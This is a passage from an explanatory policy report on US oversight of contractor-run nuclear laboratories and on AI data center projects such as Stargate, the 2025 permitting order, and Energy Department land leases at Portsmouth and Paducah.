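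The 2014 accident is stronger evidence, because LANS had been in charge for more than seven years by then. Workers at Los Alamos had packed drums of nitrate waste with a wheat-based cat litter, which can react with nitrates, instead of a mineral one. On February 14 one of the drums burst half a mile underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the government's repository in southern New Mexico. The release exposed more than 20 workers to low levels of radiation and closed the repository for almost three years.

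LANS received about $6 million of a possible $63 million in fees for that year. NNSA's *Los Alamos National Laboratory*, a public index of the contract documents, lists a notice that cut LANS's fixed fee and took back an extra contract year it had already earned. But recovering the repository cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars, and the department agreed to spend more than $70 million on projects in New Mexico to settle the state's claims. LANS then failed to earn the further award terms it needed to keep the laboratory, and Triad replaced it on November 1, 2018.

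### The Y-12 break-in

Before dawn on July 28, 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at Y-12, by then the country's main store of highly enriched uranium. They reached the storage building, painted slogans and hammered at a corner of the wall. In August, the inspector general reported that a key camera had been out of order for months, and that guards inside had heard the hammering but assumed it was maintenance work.

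The government had split site security between two contractors. B&W Y-12 managed the plant and its security equipment, while another company supplied the guards under its own contract with NNSA, so neither was responsible for the whole system. Federal oversight at the site had also been hands-off, relying on the contractor's account of its own performance. NNSA cut B&W Y-12's fee by about $12 million, and the guard company lost its contract within months. Consolidated Nuclear Security took over Y-12 in 2014, after a competition that had begun before the break-in.

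### What auditors find now

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the Energy Department's contract management on its list of high-risk programs in 1990. Since 2013, the narrowed listing has covered contracts and major projects worth at least $750 million at NNSA and the department's cleanup office, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025).

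The construction record has recently worsened. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) reports that cumulative overruns on NNSA's major projects under construction rose from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, and total delays from 9 years to 30. Two buildings of the new uranium plant at Y-12 account for about 80% of the extra cost, but seven other projects have exceeded, or are expected to exceed, their original budgets by more than 20%. NNSA officials and documents often cited poor project management by the M and O contractors, weak subcontractors or rising prices as causes.

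Subcontracts are another gap in oversight, because the main contractor prices them and the government reimburses the cost. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025) found that none of the contractors at NNSA's sites had policies that met all the steps GAO recommends for estimating the cost of fixed-price subcontracts. At cleanup sites, the department had been relying on contractors' systems of self-oversight without defining what would make them effective or setting measurable criteria for judging them. GAO recommended in a separate review that it do both, and the department agreed.

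The inspector general's report for fiscal year 2026 also describes problems on the government's side. The department lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025, or over 20%, which left fewer people to supervise the contractors. Some contractors still follow outdated cybersecurity requirements, often because nobody has funded the new ones, and some site officials resist direction from the department's chief information officer. These security problems matter for AI because the laboratories hold data and computers that a foreign government would want, and now have agreements with AI companies.

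Audits seldom lead to repayment. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the department ruled on $260.6 million of costs that auditors had questioned or found unsupported, and disallowed none of it, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). That figure overstates the problem, because it covers more than the laboratories and because many of the sums that auditors questioned in those months were fees that contractors had earned but wrongly listed as costs. All $63.6 million questioned at Lawrence Livermore, the other laboratory that designs nuclear warheads, consisted of such fees.

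### The case for contractors, and the complaint about micromanagement

Supporters of contractor-run laboratories point first to their scientific results. NNSA reports that in fiscal year 2025 Los Alamos carried out the first experiment of its kind in over 40 years on a type of advanced reactor fuel, developed a deep-learning model for studying how DNA relates to disease, and restored a method of recycling plutonium that it had lost in 2013. Such results show that contractors can run a productive laboratory, but not that federal employees would have done worse. The account also comes from NNSA, which designed and supervises the system it is evaluating.

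The evidence on staffing is more direct. Laboratory employees do not belong to the civil service, so a contractor can hire faster and pay closer to market rates. The federal hiring freeze from January to October 2025 did not cover them, and NNSA credited Triad that year with continuing to attract and keep the people it needed. Separation from the civil service also gives the work continuity when administrations or contractors change. And because the laboratories have a formal duty of objectivity, a weapons designer, who is not a subordinate of government officials, can tell them that a warhead has a problem.

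Many people inside the system think the government has eroded these advantages. In 2022 six federal officials interviewed more than 250 leaders and experts from NNSA and its contractors for *Evolving the Nuclear Security Enterprise*, an internal NNSA review (Barela, Ho et al., 2022). The review found that decisions had shifted from the sites to headquarters, where reviewers stressed compliance over judgment about risk. Federal program managers were giving low-level technical direction to laboratories that were supposed to be the technical experts. Headquarters also reviewed salaries and benefits, which hurt recruitment.

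One reason was that at least 40% of the contractors' staff, and a large share of the federal staff, had worked in the nuclear enterprise for less than five years. Barela and colleagues wanted officials to delegate more decisions to the sites. They cited the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California, where the department spent a year simplifying the contract. SLAC could then use Stanford University's personnel system and ignore certain departmental orders.

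The complaint deserves weight because federal officials made it about their own agency, although the contractors they interviewed had an obvious interest in lighter supervision. At Y-12, however, officials had supervised too little because they trusted the contractor. An agency can supervise salaries too closely and security cameras too loosely, and changing the overall amount of oversight would not fix both problems. GAO reported in 2025 that NNSA was carrying out many of the review's reforms but had no process for monitoring their progress.

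### How well fees discipline contractors

The government quickly took money from the contractors at Los Alamos and Y-12 after a disaster at each site, but the threat of losing that money had not prevented either one. Los Alamos is the clearest test, because the maximum fee rose almost tenfold in 2006 and the laboratory still sent out the drum that closed the repository. Both cases became famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how many accidents the fees prevented. They do show that even with a large fee, someone still has to check what goes into the drums.

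One problem is that the fee goes to the parent companies, while the people who pack waste or watch cameras earn salaries. Barela and colleagues heard repeatedly that the award fee did not motivate most of the workforce or even the top leaders of the laboratories and plants. It did make senior leaders and corporate boards eager to score well, which is different from doing the work well. With one exception, the leaders of the sites agreed that their parent companies brought no substantive or lasting benefit. The one clear advantage the review found in the award fee is that many more companies now bid for the contracts.

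The scores also vary little. According to Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*, contractors at seven of NNSA's eight sites earned between 89% and 92% of their award fees that year, though its summary omits the eighth score. The contractors may all have performed well, but a company that expects about 90% in an ordinary year stands to gain or lose only a few million dollars through its conduct, unless something terrible happens.

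Fees tied to definite milestones work differently. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, the contractor earned only about $13 million of a possible $32 million in milestone-based incentive fees after what NNSA said was underperformance on a new plutonium plant. This fits the theory of Hart and colleagues that contracts work best for what the buyer can specify. Barela and colleagues reached a similar view from experience. They wanted NNSA to keep award fees for complex construction projects but replace most award fees for running laboratories with fixed fees and the prospect of five-year extensions.

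Replacing the contractor is a heavier penalty than cutting its fee, but it also burdens the government. According to the same review, a competition occupies a site's leaders for about two years, and 70 to 120 senior people at each site must leave or reapply for their jobs. Others turn down promotions to avoid being in that group. Almost everyone below that level stays and keeps their habits, and part of the old management sometimes stays too. The University of California, for example, ran Los Alamos alone until 2006 and as a member of LANS until 2018, and has since helped run it as a member of Triad.

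## Stargate and government endorsement of private projects

Stargate, the best-known American AI buildout, began without the government money or land that the national laboratories run on. President Trump announced it at the White House on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the cloud company Oracle. He said the new company would invest at least $500 billion in American AI infrastructure and create over 100,000 jobs "almost immediately".

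OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) set out the terms. The companies would spend $100 billion immediately and the rest over four years, all on infrastructure for OpenAI. The first equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. SoftBank took financial responsibility, OpenAI took operational responsibility, and Son became chairman. The statement gave the government no role.

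Trump promised "emergency declarations" to help the companies get electricity and said they could build power plants beside their data centers (*Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, 2025). Elon Musk, who was advising Trump and owned a rival AI company, wrote that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured". When a reporter raised this two days after the event, Trump said he didn't know whether the partners had the money. He added, "The government's not putting up anything" (Latin Times, 2025).

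### From joint venture to brand

In February 2026 the news site The Information reported that the joint venture had hired no staff and was developing no data centers, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. The partners had argued over who was responsible for what. OpenAI then tried to build its own data centers, but lenders would not back billion-dollar projects for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. The report relies on three people involved in the venture, and all three companies declined to comment.

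OpenAI went back to its partners and made a separate deal with each. Oracle agreed in July 2025 to supply 4.5 GW at several American sites. The two companies share the costs of delays and overruns, as well as any savings. This falls between the fixed-price and cost-plus contracts described earlier, since each side has some reason to keep costs down. At a site in Milam County, Texas, SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy will develop and own the project, while OpenAI will sign a long lease and control the design.

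OpenAI also missed its target of securing 10 GW from Oracle and SoftBank by the end of 2025, and bought capacity from Amazon, Google and others. By late April 2026 it had signed contracts for 10 GW in the United States, a goal it had set for 2029. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) said Stargate had become a "catchall brand" for OpenAI's data center plans, which also include a Stargate UK.

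### What the companies have built

Contracted capacity is a poor guide to how much is running. Epoch AI's survey *OpenAI Stargate* (April 2026) found active development at seven American sites and put the running capacity at 0.6 GW, all of it in Abilene, Texas. A later entry in Epoch AI's data center directory, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, suggests that this figure was too high. It counts only two of the site's eight buildings as running that April, because Oracle stated on April 22 that 200 MW were operating there.

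In the newest and much higher count, Epoch AI estimates that all eight buildings were running by November 1, 2026, with 824 megawatts of computing equipment. The whole site, including cooling, can draw about 1.2 gigawatts. Oracle confirmed in September that it had delivered six buildings. Epoch AI inferred the completion of the last two from satellite images and the pace of earlier ones.

The other sites are still under construction or barely started. Epoch AI expects most of them to be finished in late 2028. The table uses Epoch AI's survey and later directory entries, including *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* and *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*. The New Mexico cost is calculated from the cost per megawatt at the other unfinished sites.

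| Site | Owner of the chips | Planned computing equipment (MW) | Estimated cost ($ billion) | Main power source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 (running) | 31 | On-site gas and grid |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle | 1,400 | 53 | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle | 1,750 | 66 | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | SoftBank | 857 | 33 | On-site, type unknown |
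| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Oracle | 902 | 34 | Grid |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Oracle | 988 | 37 | Grid |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | Under 300 for the whole site | Unknown | Grid |

About an eighth of the planned computing equipment is running, excluding Lordstown. The six sites would cost roughly $255 billion, or half of what Trump announced. A 10 GW campus in Ohio would more than make up the difference if SB Energy built all of it. OpenAI leased that campus in August 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*).

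Plans have changed even at sites where work had begun. OpenAI dropped an expansion of Abilene to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took the neighboring 0.9 GW site. In September 2025 the companies said Lordstown was on track to operate in 2026, according to Construction Dive. In April 2026, Epoch AI saw some cleared land there but no large-scale data center construction.

### Whether the endorsement changed anything

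At the White House, Son told Trump that the partners would not have gone ahead unless he had won the election, and Ellison said the project would be "impossible" without him. Ellison then said the first data centers were already under construction in Texas. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing at Abilene to May 2024, almost eight months before the event, when Biden was president. NewsNation's *No, the government is not giving Chat GPT $500 billion* points out that The Information had reported on the plan even earlier, in March 2024.

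Abilene's pace was ordinary for a large data center site. The first building took about 16 months from land clearing to operation, and the whole campus took about 29 months. According to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), the large sites in Epoch AI's database take between just over a year and about 3.6 years.

Companies have also built at the same scale without a White House launch. In late November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Abilene third in the world by the power of its computing equipment. Colossus 2, which Musk's company SpaceXAI owns in Memphis, ranked first with 1,246 megawatts, and Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, ranked second with 1,037. Meta's Prometheus followed Abilene with 676, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta had 636. The order is approximate. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch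 AI expects about one estimate in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. Colossus 2 is an imperfect comparison because Musk had his own access to the White House in early 2025.

An endorsement might still have made it easier to raise money. Oracle's shares closed 7% higher on the day of the announcement (Nolan, 2025, *What is the 'Stargate' AI project?*), but the event began at 5:19 p.m., after regular trading had ended, so investors must have been reacting to advance reports or to something else. In May 2025, Abilene's developer, Crusoe, and two financial partners secured $11.6 billion for the second phase of the campus, a project that was already well under way, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*. When OpenAI sought loans for its own data centers, the president's public support did not persuade the lenders.

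The other six sites are harder to judge because work on them began after the announcement, between mid-2025 and early 2026. Trump's support may have encouraged the partners to commit to them, but so may pressure from competitors, who were expanding quickly at the same time. The construction record doesn't show how much each contributed.

### The permitting order of July 2025

Trump's more practical contribution was an executive order that he signed on July 23, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI. A project qualifies for help if it meets any one of four tests:

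- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending.
- It adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load.
- It protects national security.
- The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

Any data center that fits the definition already passes the second test. The other tests matter mainly for suppliers, because the order also covers projects such as power lines, gas turbines and chip factories. The order names no company, so Stargate's rivals can use it on the same terms.

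The order mainly targets the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. Agencies can skip the full study for a "categorical exclusion", a type of action that normally has no significant effect. The order gave agencies ten days to list existing exclusions that could help qualifying projects, and directed the White House's Council on Environmental Quality to work with them on new ones.

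The order also narrows what counts as a major federal action. It excludes financial aid if the agency lacks substantial control over how the recipient uses it, and it presumes that an agency lacks such control when it pays less than half of a project's cost. Epoch AI's estimates for the Stargate sites work out to about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so an agency could lend almost $19 billion to a 1 GW site and still be presumed to lack control. An agency that wants to avoid a review therefore has a reason to leave decisions to the company.

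Several other reviews become shorter or more predictable:

- Under a 2015 law known as FAST-41, the federal permitting council can put qualifying projects on a public dashboard with schedules for faster review.
- The Environmental Protection Agency must help speed up permits by changing rules under the clean air, clean water, toxic substances and hazardous waste laws. It must also identify polluted sites that developers could reuse.
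- On federal sites that the interior and energy departments select, wildlife officials will consult once on the common construction work of the next ten years, instead of project by project.
- The Army must consider whether data centers need their own nationwide permit for work that affects wetlands and waterways.

The order told the commerce secretary to launch a financial support initiative that "could include" loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, which are promises to buy a project's output. It set no amount, and any spending depends on money from Congress. The order also gave new instructions for offering federal land and revoked President Biden's January 2025 order on leasing federal sites for data centers, which Trump had said at the Stargate event he would keep.

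The law firm Beveridge & Diamond warned in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development* that many parts of the order require agencies to change existing regulations, a lengthy process that is likely to bring lawsuits.

### What a president cannot grant

A company building on private land with private money may need few federal approvals. It depends much more on state and local governments, and an executive order cannot give consent on their behalf. State commissions regulate the utilities that would supply the power, including DTE Energy, which is to provide all the electricity for the Michigan site. Counties and towns control zoning.

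The Shackelford County site depends heavily on state permits because it will run on its own gas plant. The first permit covered less than half of the power the campus needs. Texas paused approvals of gas plants at data centers for two months in the fall of 2026. In November it allowed the supplier, VoltaGrid, to install 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of 2,582 megawatts, as Thomas (2026) reported in the newsletter of Cleanview, which tracks data center projects. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa campaigned on pausing all data center permits until Texas adopts new safeguards. She takes office in January 2027 and says she cannot stop projects that already have permits.

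Local voters have been more hostile. On November 3, 2026, they favored limiting data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures against data centers, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 measures in favor of data centers, including four in Wilmington, Ohio, that would have rezoned residential land. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for certain developments. Voters' concerns included electricity costs and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026), and pollution, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026).

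These votes are not a national sample, because towns are more likely to hold them when residents are already fighting a project. Nine of the 40 results were advisory, but the binding ones decide what companies may build in those places, regardless of the president's position. Lordstown, which has one of the seven Stargate sites, had banned future data centers by April 2026.

OpenAI responded two days after the vote with new commitments about its data centers, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*. The commitments covered energy, water and infrastructure costs, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026), which also reported that the company was discussing whether to revise its capacity expectations for 2027.

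### Who controls Stargate

The federal government gained no control rights from the Stargate announcement. The companies described the project as a "strategic capability" for national security, but the published terms gave the government no shares, board seat, veto, right of inspection or reserved computing capacity. The permitting order added none of these. If officials wanted tighter security at Abilene, they would have to rely on general laws, negotiate as a customer or ask the companies to improve it voluntarily.

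The companies set the goal and divided control among themselves. At Abilene, Crusoe built the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Much of what the public knows about progress there comes from satellite images, state filings and Oracle's calls with investors. Ellison told the White House audience that ten buildings were under construction at Abilene, but the finished campus has eight.

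The federal government guaranteed nothing when it endorsed Stargate, so losses fall first on the companies and their investors. The public could still pay through higher electricity bills if utilities build capacity for data centers that close early or never open. In that case, state regulators have more power than the president to decide who pays.

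## Leasing federal land for AI data centers

The Energy Department owns large areas of land around its laboratories and former weapons plants, and since 2025 it has offered some of this land to companies that want to build AI data centers. A lease ties the government to a project more closely than an endorsement does, because it creates a contract with the developer and keeps the land in public ownership. How much control the government gets depends on the lease terms and on how much of the project is on the leased land.

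### From 16 sites to four

The Department of Energy began by naming 16 possible locations on April 3, 2025, in *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025), and asked companies for ideas. It wanted construction to begin by the end of 2025 and the first data centers to open by the end of 2027, according to its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands*.

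On July 24, 2025, the Department of Energy chose four sites from the list, all with a history of nuclear work. In the department's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025), Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the program "a bold step to accelerate the next Manhattan Project". The department then invited proposals for each site separately. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* gives the acreage and deadlines.

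| Site | Land on offer | Invitation issued | Proposals due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | 44,000 acres | September 9, 2025 | November 7, 2025 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | About 245 acres in two places | September 30, 2025 | December 1, 2025 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 250 to 450 acres, from tracts of over 3,100 | September 30, 2025 | December 6, 2025 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | About 785 acres | October 31, 2025 | January 30, 2026 |

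### What the solicitations offered

The department offered little besides land. Its announcement for Oak Ridge, *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025), describes long-term leases "solely funded by the applicants". The tenant would build, operate and eventually decommission the project, and would have to arrange its own grid connection. The lease language that Perkins Coie quotes from the solicitations lists "owning" among the tenant's purposes, so the buildings and computers would be privately owned, on federal land. It also lists restoring the site afterward.

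The tenant would take the land "as is, where is", meaning the landlord makes no promises about its condition. These terms are common in property deals, but they are riskier for the tenant on a former nuclear site, where a company may find contamination or have to work around an ongoing cleanup.

The department said it would judge proposals on their technology, finances and plans for getting permits. It expected 6 to 18 months of development, one or two years of construction and at least ten years of operation. It preferred newer energy sources such as advanced nuclear and geothermal power. None of the solicitations included a promise to buy computing or anything else from the tenant. A developer would therefore need a commercial customer before lenders would consider financing the project, and that customer would have priority in using the machines.

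Perkins Coie doubted that federal land would be much of a shortcut. Developers would still have to negotiate complex leases and go through environmental review, and the firm thought grid connections remained the largest weakness of big new power projects.

### How SB Energy came to Portsmouth

The project that has advanced furthest is at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, a closed uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio, rather than at one of the four sites. The plant was on the original list of 16, as CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants* notes, but the department passed over it in July 2025, saying it was still evaluating other sites.

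On November 17, 2025, the Department of Energy gave notice in *Lease of Real Property (Batch 1 Property) at Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (2025) that it proposed to lease out 189 acres at the plant. It relied on the Hall Amendment, a 1993 law that lets it lease out land it does not need at sites it is closing or reconfiguring, and on a regulation about transferring such land for economic development. The regulation lets a would-be tenant start the process by submitting a proposal.

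The tenant was an affiliate of SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary behind Stargate's Milam County site. Baxtel's *SB Energy*, an entry in a data center directory, dates the lease to February 2026. *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026) reports that the Trump administration announced the project in the middle of that month as part of a trade deal with Japan. In its announcements, the department called the arrangement a "unique public-private partnership", mentioned no rival bids and did not explain how it had picked the company. The sequence suggests that the two governments and SoftBank negotiated the arrangement as part of the trade talks, without a competition like those at the other four sites, though the published record does not settle this.

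Officials and executives broke ground at Portsmouth on March 20, 2026, but the lease was at a much earlier stage. The Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2026), signed almost six weeks later on April 29, cleared the tenant's environmental assessment of the land. According to the form, the tenant is Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC, and the lease runs in phases. In the first phase, the tenant studies whether the campus is feasible and what permits, design and construction it would need.

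### A federal project mostly on private land

In March, the Department of Energy (2026) described the project as 10 GW of data centers with 10 GW of new power generation, at least 9.2 GW of it from natural gas. The 10 GW is the power supply for the whole site. Salley (2026) reported in *Beyond the PORTS Fence* that SB Energy's registration statement for its planned stock market listing gives 8,024 MW of computing equipment in 17 buildings. That is almost ten times the amount at Abilene.

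The department also said it was leasing federal land "for the construction of the data center campus", which suggests that the campus would be built on that land. Two months later, SB Energy applied to Ohio's environmental regulator for permission to build a 10 GW complex on about 1,016 acres of private land, mostly farmland north and east of the old plant. When Forster asked whether the company now planned two complexes, a spokesperson said it planned only one, spread over both properties, and that the layout was not final.

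The private share has since grown. SB Energy put the private land at about 2,700 acres in its *FAST-41 Initiation Notice*, an application for the federal permitting help described earlier. The registration statement is the best guide, since investors can sue a company that misstates such details. According to Salley, it places a substantial majority of the buildings outside the department's property. The 189 leased acres are about 7% of the combined area, and Baxtel associates them with only the first building.

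Federal land still offers SB Energy some advantages. Forster points out that the company pays no property tax on it. The old plant also used huge amounts of electricity, and its closure freed capacity on the transmission lines that served it. *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of the company's filings, quotes SB Energy as saying that this capacity is available "in part because of the retirement" of the plant. The same lines can serve buildings on the farmland next door, so the company can benefit from them without putting everything on the leased land.

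Moving onto private land has in one respect increased federal review of the project. The Energy Department decided that the 189-acre lease and the tenant's site assessment were exempt from a full environmental study. But SB Energy expects to need an individual permit from the Army Corps of Engineers for the project's effects on the private land, and that permit requires a review under the National Environmental Policy Act. The company asked the permitting council for help with the Corps and wrote that it was not requesting permitting support from the Energy Department.

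Ohio also has to approve the gas plants. The state siting board has scheduled hearings on a 1.77 GW plant for December 10, 2026, and January 6, 2027, while a 5 GW plant had no formal application by mid-November, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Nobody had applied to build the gas pipeline as of November 12. Satellite images from late October and early November showed cleared land near the first two building sites but no foundations.

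The department is therefore about a year behind its goal of starting construction in 2025. The first capacity at Portsmouth is due in 2028, later than the department's original target for opening. If SB Energy builds as fast as Crusoe did at Abilene, the first building could open in early 2028, provided the power is ready.

### OpenAI's lease of the buildings

SB Energy will own and operate the data centers, and OpenAI will rent all of them. According to Baxtel, 17 SB Energy subsidiaries each signed a lease for one building with an OpenAI affiliate in August 2026. The companies' own documents consistently give the lease term as 20 years, though Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* reported ten. NVIDIA (2026), the chipmaker that will be the site's only supplier of AI computing systems, announced a 20-year lease. *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year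 Lease with OpenAI* (2026), by SB Energy's law firm Kirkland & Ellis, gives the same term, and Cape Fear Advisors reached the same figure from SB Energy's filings.

The leases are "triple-net", so OpenAI will pay the taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. NVIDIA guarantees part of the payments. OpenAI can end a lease if SB Energy misses certain milestones, and SB Energy can end one if OpenAI's financial backing doesn't arrive on time.

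Even on the federal land, the department's contract is with the tenant, SB Energy's affiliate, and OpenAI will be the tenant's customer. If officials wanted OpenAI to change how it protects a model, they would have to use whatever rights they had against the tenant or approach OpenAI another way.

They have also chosen an inexperienced company, SB Energy, as OpenAI's landlord. SB Energy began in 2019 as a renewable energy developer. As of June 2026 it operated about 2.2 GW of solar and battery projects but no data centers or gas plants, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026). The company told investors it could not assure them it would finish Portsmouth on time or at all.

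### What the landlord receives

The department has not given a rent in its announcements of the Portsmouth deal. The Hall Amendment lets it charge less than the market rate and accept payment in kind, such as property maintenance, so the cash rent could be small.

The cleanup is probably the benefit that matters most to the department. SB Energy has committed to paying for accelerated cleanup at Portsmouth, according to the department's March fact sheet. Four days later, the department's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) described the commitment more modestly as "helping fund" the work. Neither document gives an amount, so it is hard to judge how much the company would contribute to a cleanup that will cost billions of dollars and continue into the next decade.

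Other benefits are meant for electricity customers. SB Energy is to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission lines and substations, which it will build with the utility AEP Ohio, and to make spare generating and transmission capacity available to the grid. The two companies will also agree on a special electricity rate that requires the project to pay for the plants and lines built for it, whether or not it uses the power. During emergencies, the campus would cut its consumption or send backup power to the grid. If the companies honor these terms and the campus closes early, households should be largely protected from paying for the infrastructure built to serve it.

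SB Energy promised a $40 million fund for the surrounding communities, and OpenAI later added another $40 million. Pike County is asking for much more. On November 18, 2026, its commissioners approved a non-binding term sheet that had been finalized at 1:30 that morning (Salley, 2026). The county proposes that the company pay $1.5 billion in place of property taxes, in return for a full 15-year exemption for each building (Pike County, 2026).

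Only $120 million of this would be due regardless of construction progress, in installments through 2029. The rest depends on how much is built, at about $5.4 million a year for each operating building. If SB Energy finished five buildings and stopped, the county and its schools would receive about $526 million over 15 years. The proposal also includes $300 million in three payments, due when financing closes for the first, third and fifth buildings, if a new port authority approves a sales tax exemption for construction materials. These sums partly replace taxes the company would otherwise owe, so they aren't a pure gain. The county has published more precise financial terms for its cooperation than the federal landlord has.

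The public has no guaranteed share of the computing. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) says the data center "could have dedicated support" for research on fusion, quantum computing and national security, but does not commit anyone to providing it. OpenAI has since leased the full 8 GW, so a national laboratory that wanted time on those machines would have to get it from OpenAI.

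### Paducah, Oak Ridge and the other sites

Paducah is the only one of the four original sites where the department has announced a developer. The department announced the project on July 29, 2026, in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). It expected about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. The developers are the power company NextEra Energy and the investment firm Brookfield. Tamborrino (2026) put the cost at $100 billion in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, while Axios described the plans in August as early stage. The department had already leased 100 acres at Paducah to General Matter for a private uranium enrichment plant, as it announced in *Energy Department Turns Liabilities Into Assets*.

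The Department of Energy has for now turned down the proposals that companies submitted for Oak Ridge by the December 2025 deadline. A spokesman told Hellbender Press, a regional environmental journal, that the department would focus on completing and signing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah (*DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, 2026). He gave no other reason and did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

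The land at Oak Ridge also had complications. One parcel covers 95 acres near the national laboratory, and the other covers 150 acres at the former K-25 site, where Union Carbide once enriched uranium for the Army. Of those 150 acres, 83 belong to a national historical park. The department had opened a platform for visitors to view the K-25 site only five weeks before it invited data center proposals. The two surrounding counties have since adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers, but these do not apply within the city of Oak Ridge.

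Idaho planned to announce its selections by December 19, 2025, and Savannah River accepted proposals until that month. Neither was among the leases that the spokesman said the department was working to complete in August 2026. The department has therefore narrowed its effort to two closed enrichment plants, both with strong grid connections and large areas of surplus land.

### Military bases and public lands

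A separate law, Section 2667 of Title 10 of the US Code, lets the Army and the Air Force lease out parts of their bases that they do not currently need. The tenant must pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind, for example by building or repairing something for the base. In October 2025 the Air Force invited data center proposals for more than 3,000 acres at five bases. The Army is also leasing land for data centers.

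By law, a lease of military land must normally allow the secretary of the service to revoke it at any time. The secretary can leave that clause out if doing so serves national defense or the public interest, and a developer seeking billions of dollars in loans has a strong reason to ask for this. Whether a particular lease keeps the clause will indicate how much control the service was willing to give up for investment.

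The Interior Department, which manages most federal land in the West, found that 91.3 million acres could be used for data centers, an area almost the size of Montana. The figure is a poor measure of what companies are likely to build, since SB Energy needs roughly 3,000 acres for one of the largest campuses in the world. Land is plentiful in the United States, and a remote tract without transmission lines or a gas supply has little value to a developer.

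### The same ground when the government owned the plant

The Atomic Energy Commission chose the Portsmouth site in 1952 for its power and water. According to PORTSfuture's *Powering It All Vol 1* (2026), the plant operated from 1954 to 2001, enriching uranium first for nuclear weapons and later for commercial reactors. A subsidiary of the tire company Goodyear ran it under contract for its first three decades. The government owned the plant as well as the land, decided how much uranium it wanted, took the product, and could replace the operator, as the Army did when DuPont left Hanford.

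A ground lease reverses most of this. SB Energy decides what to build and OpenAI decides what to run on it. OpenAI will keep any models it trains there, and the department's published terms include no right to inspect them, limit their use or reserve part of the output. The government cannot change operators without buying the buildings or waiting for the lease to end. Its remaining rights as a landlord apply only to the 189 acres, so if the department evicted the tenant for breaking the lease, the buildings on the neighboring farmland could keep running.

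The government may gain more influence through the power supply. Under the trade arrangement with Japan, the gas plants are supposed to belong to a company owned jointly by the US Commerce Department and an arm of a Japanese state bank, and a SoftBank affiliate would operate them. The owner of a data center's main power source has a strong bargaining position. But SB Energy told investors that it had no agreement, binding or otherwise, with any government body about who would fund, build, own or run the plants.

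Taxpayers give up control but avoid most of the cost. They paid for the old plant and are still paying to clean it up. Private companies are to finance the data centers, and at the four sites with solicitations, the tenant must also clear the land afterward. That requirement protects taxpayers only if the tenant can pay. The Portsmouth tenant is a limited liability company set up for the project, so unless a parent company has guaranteed its obligations, the department could be left with unfinished buildings and a tenant with few assets to claim.

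## Loans, guarantees and trade-deal money

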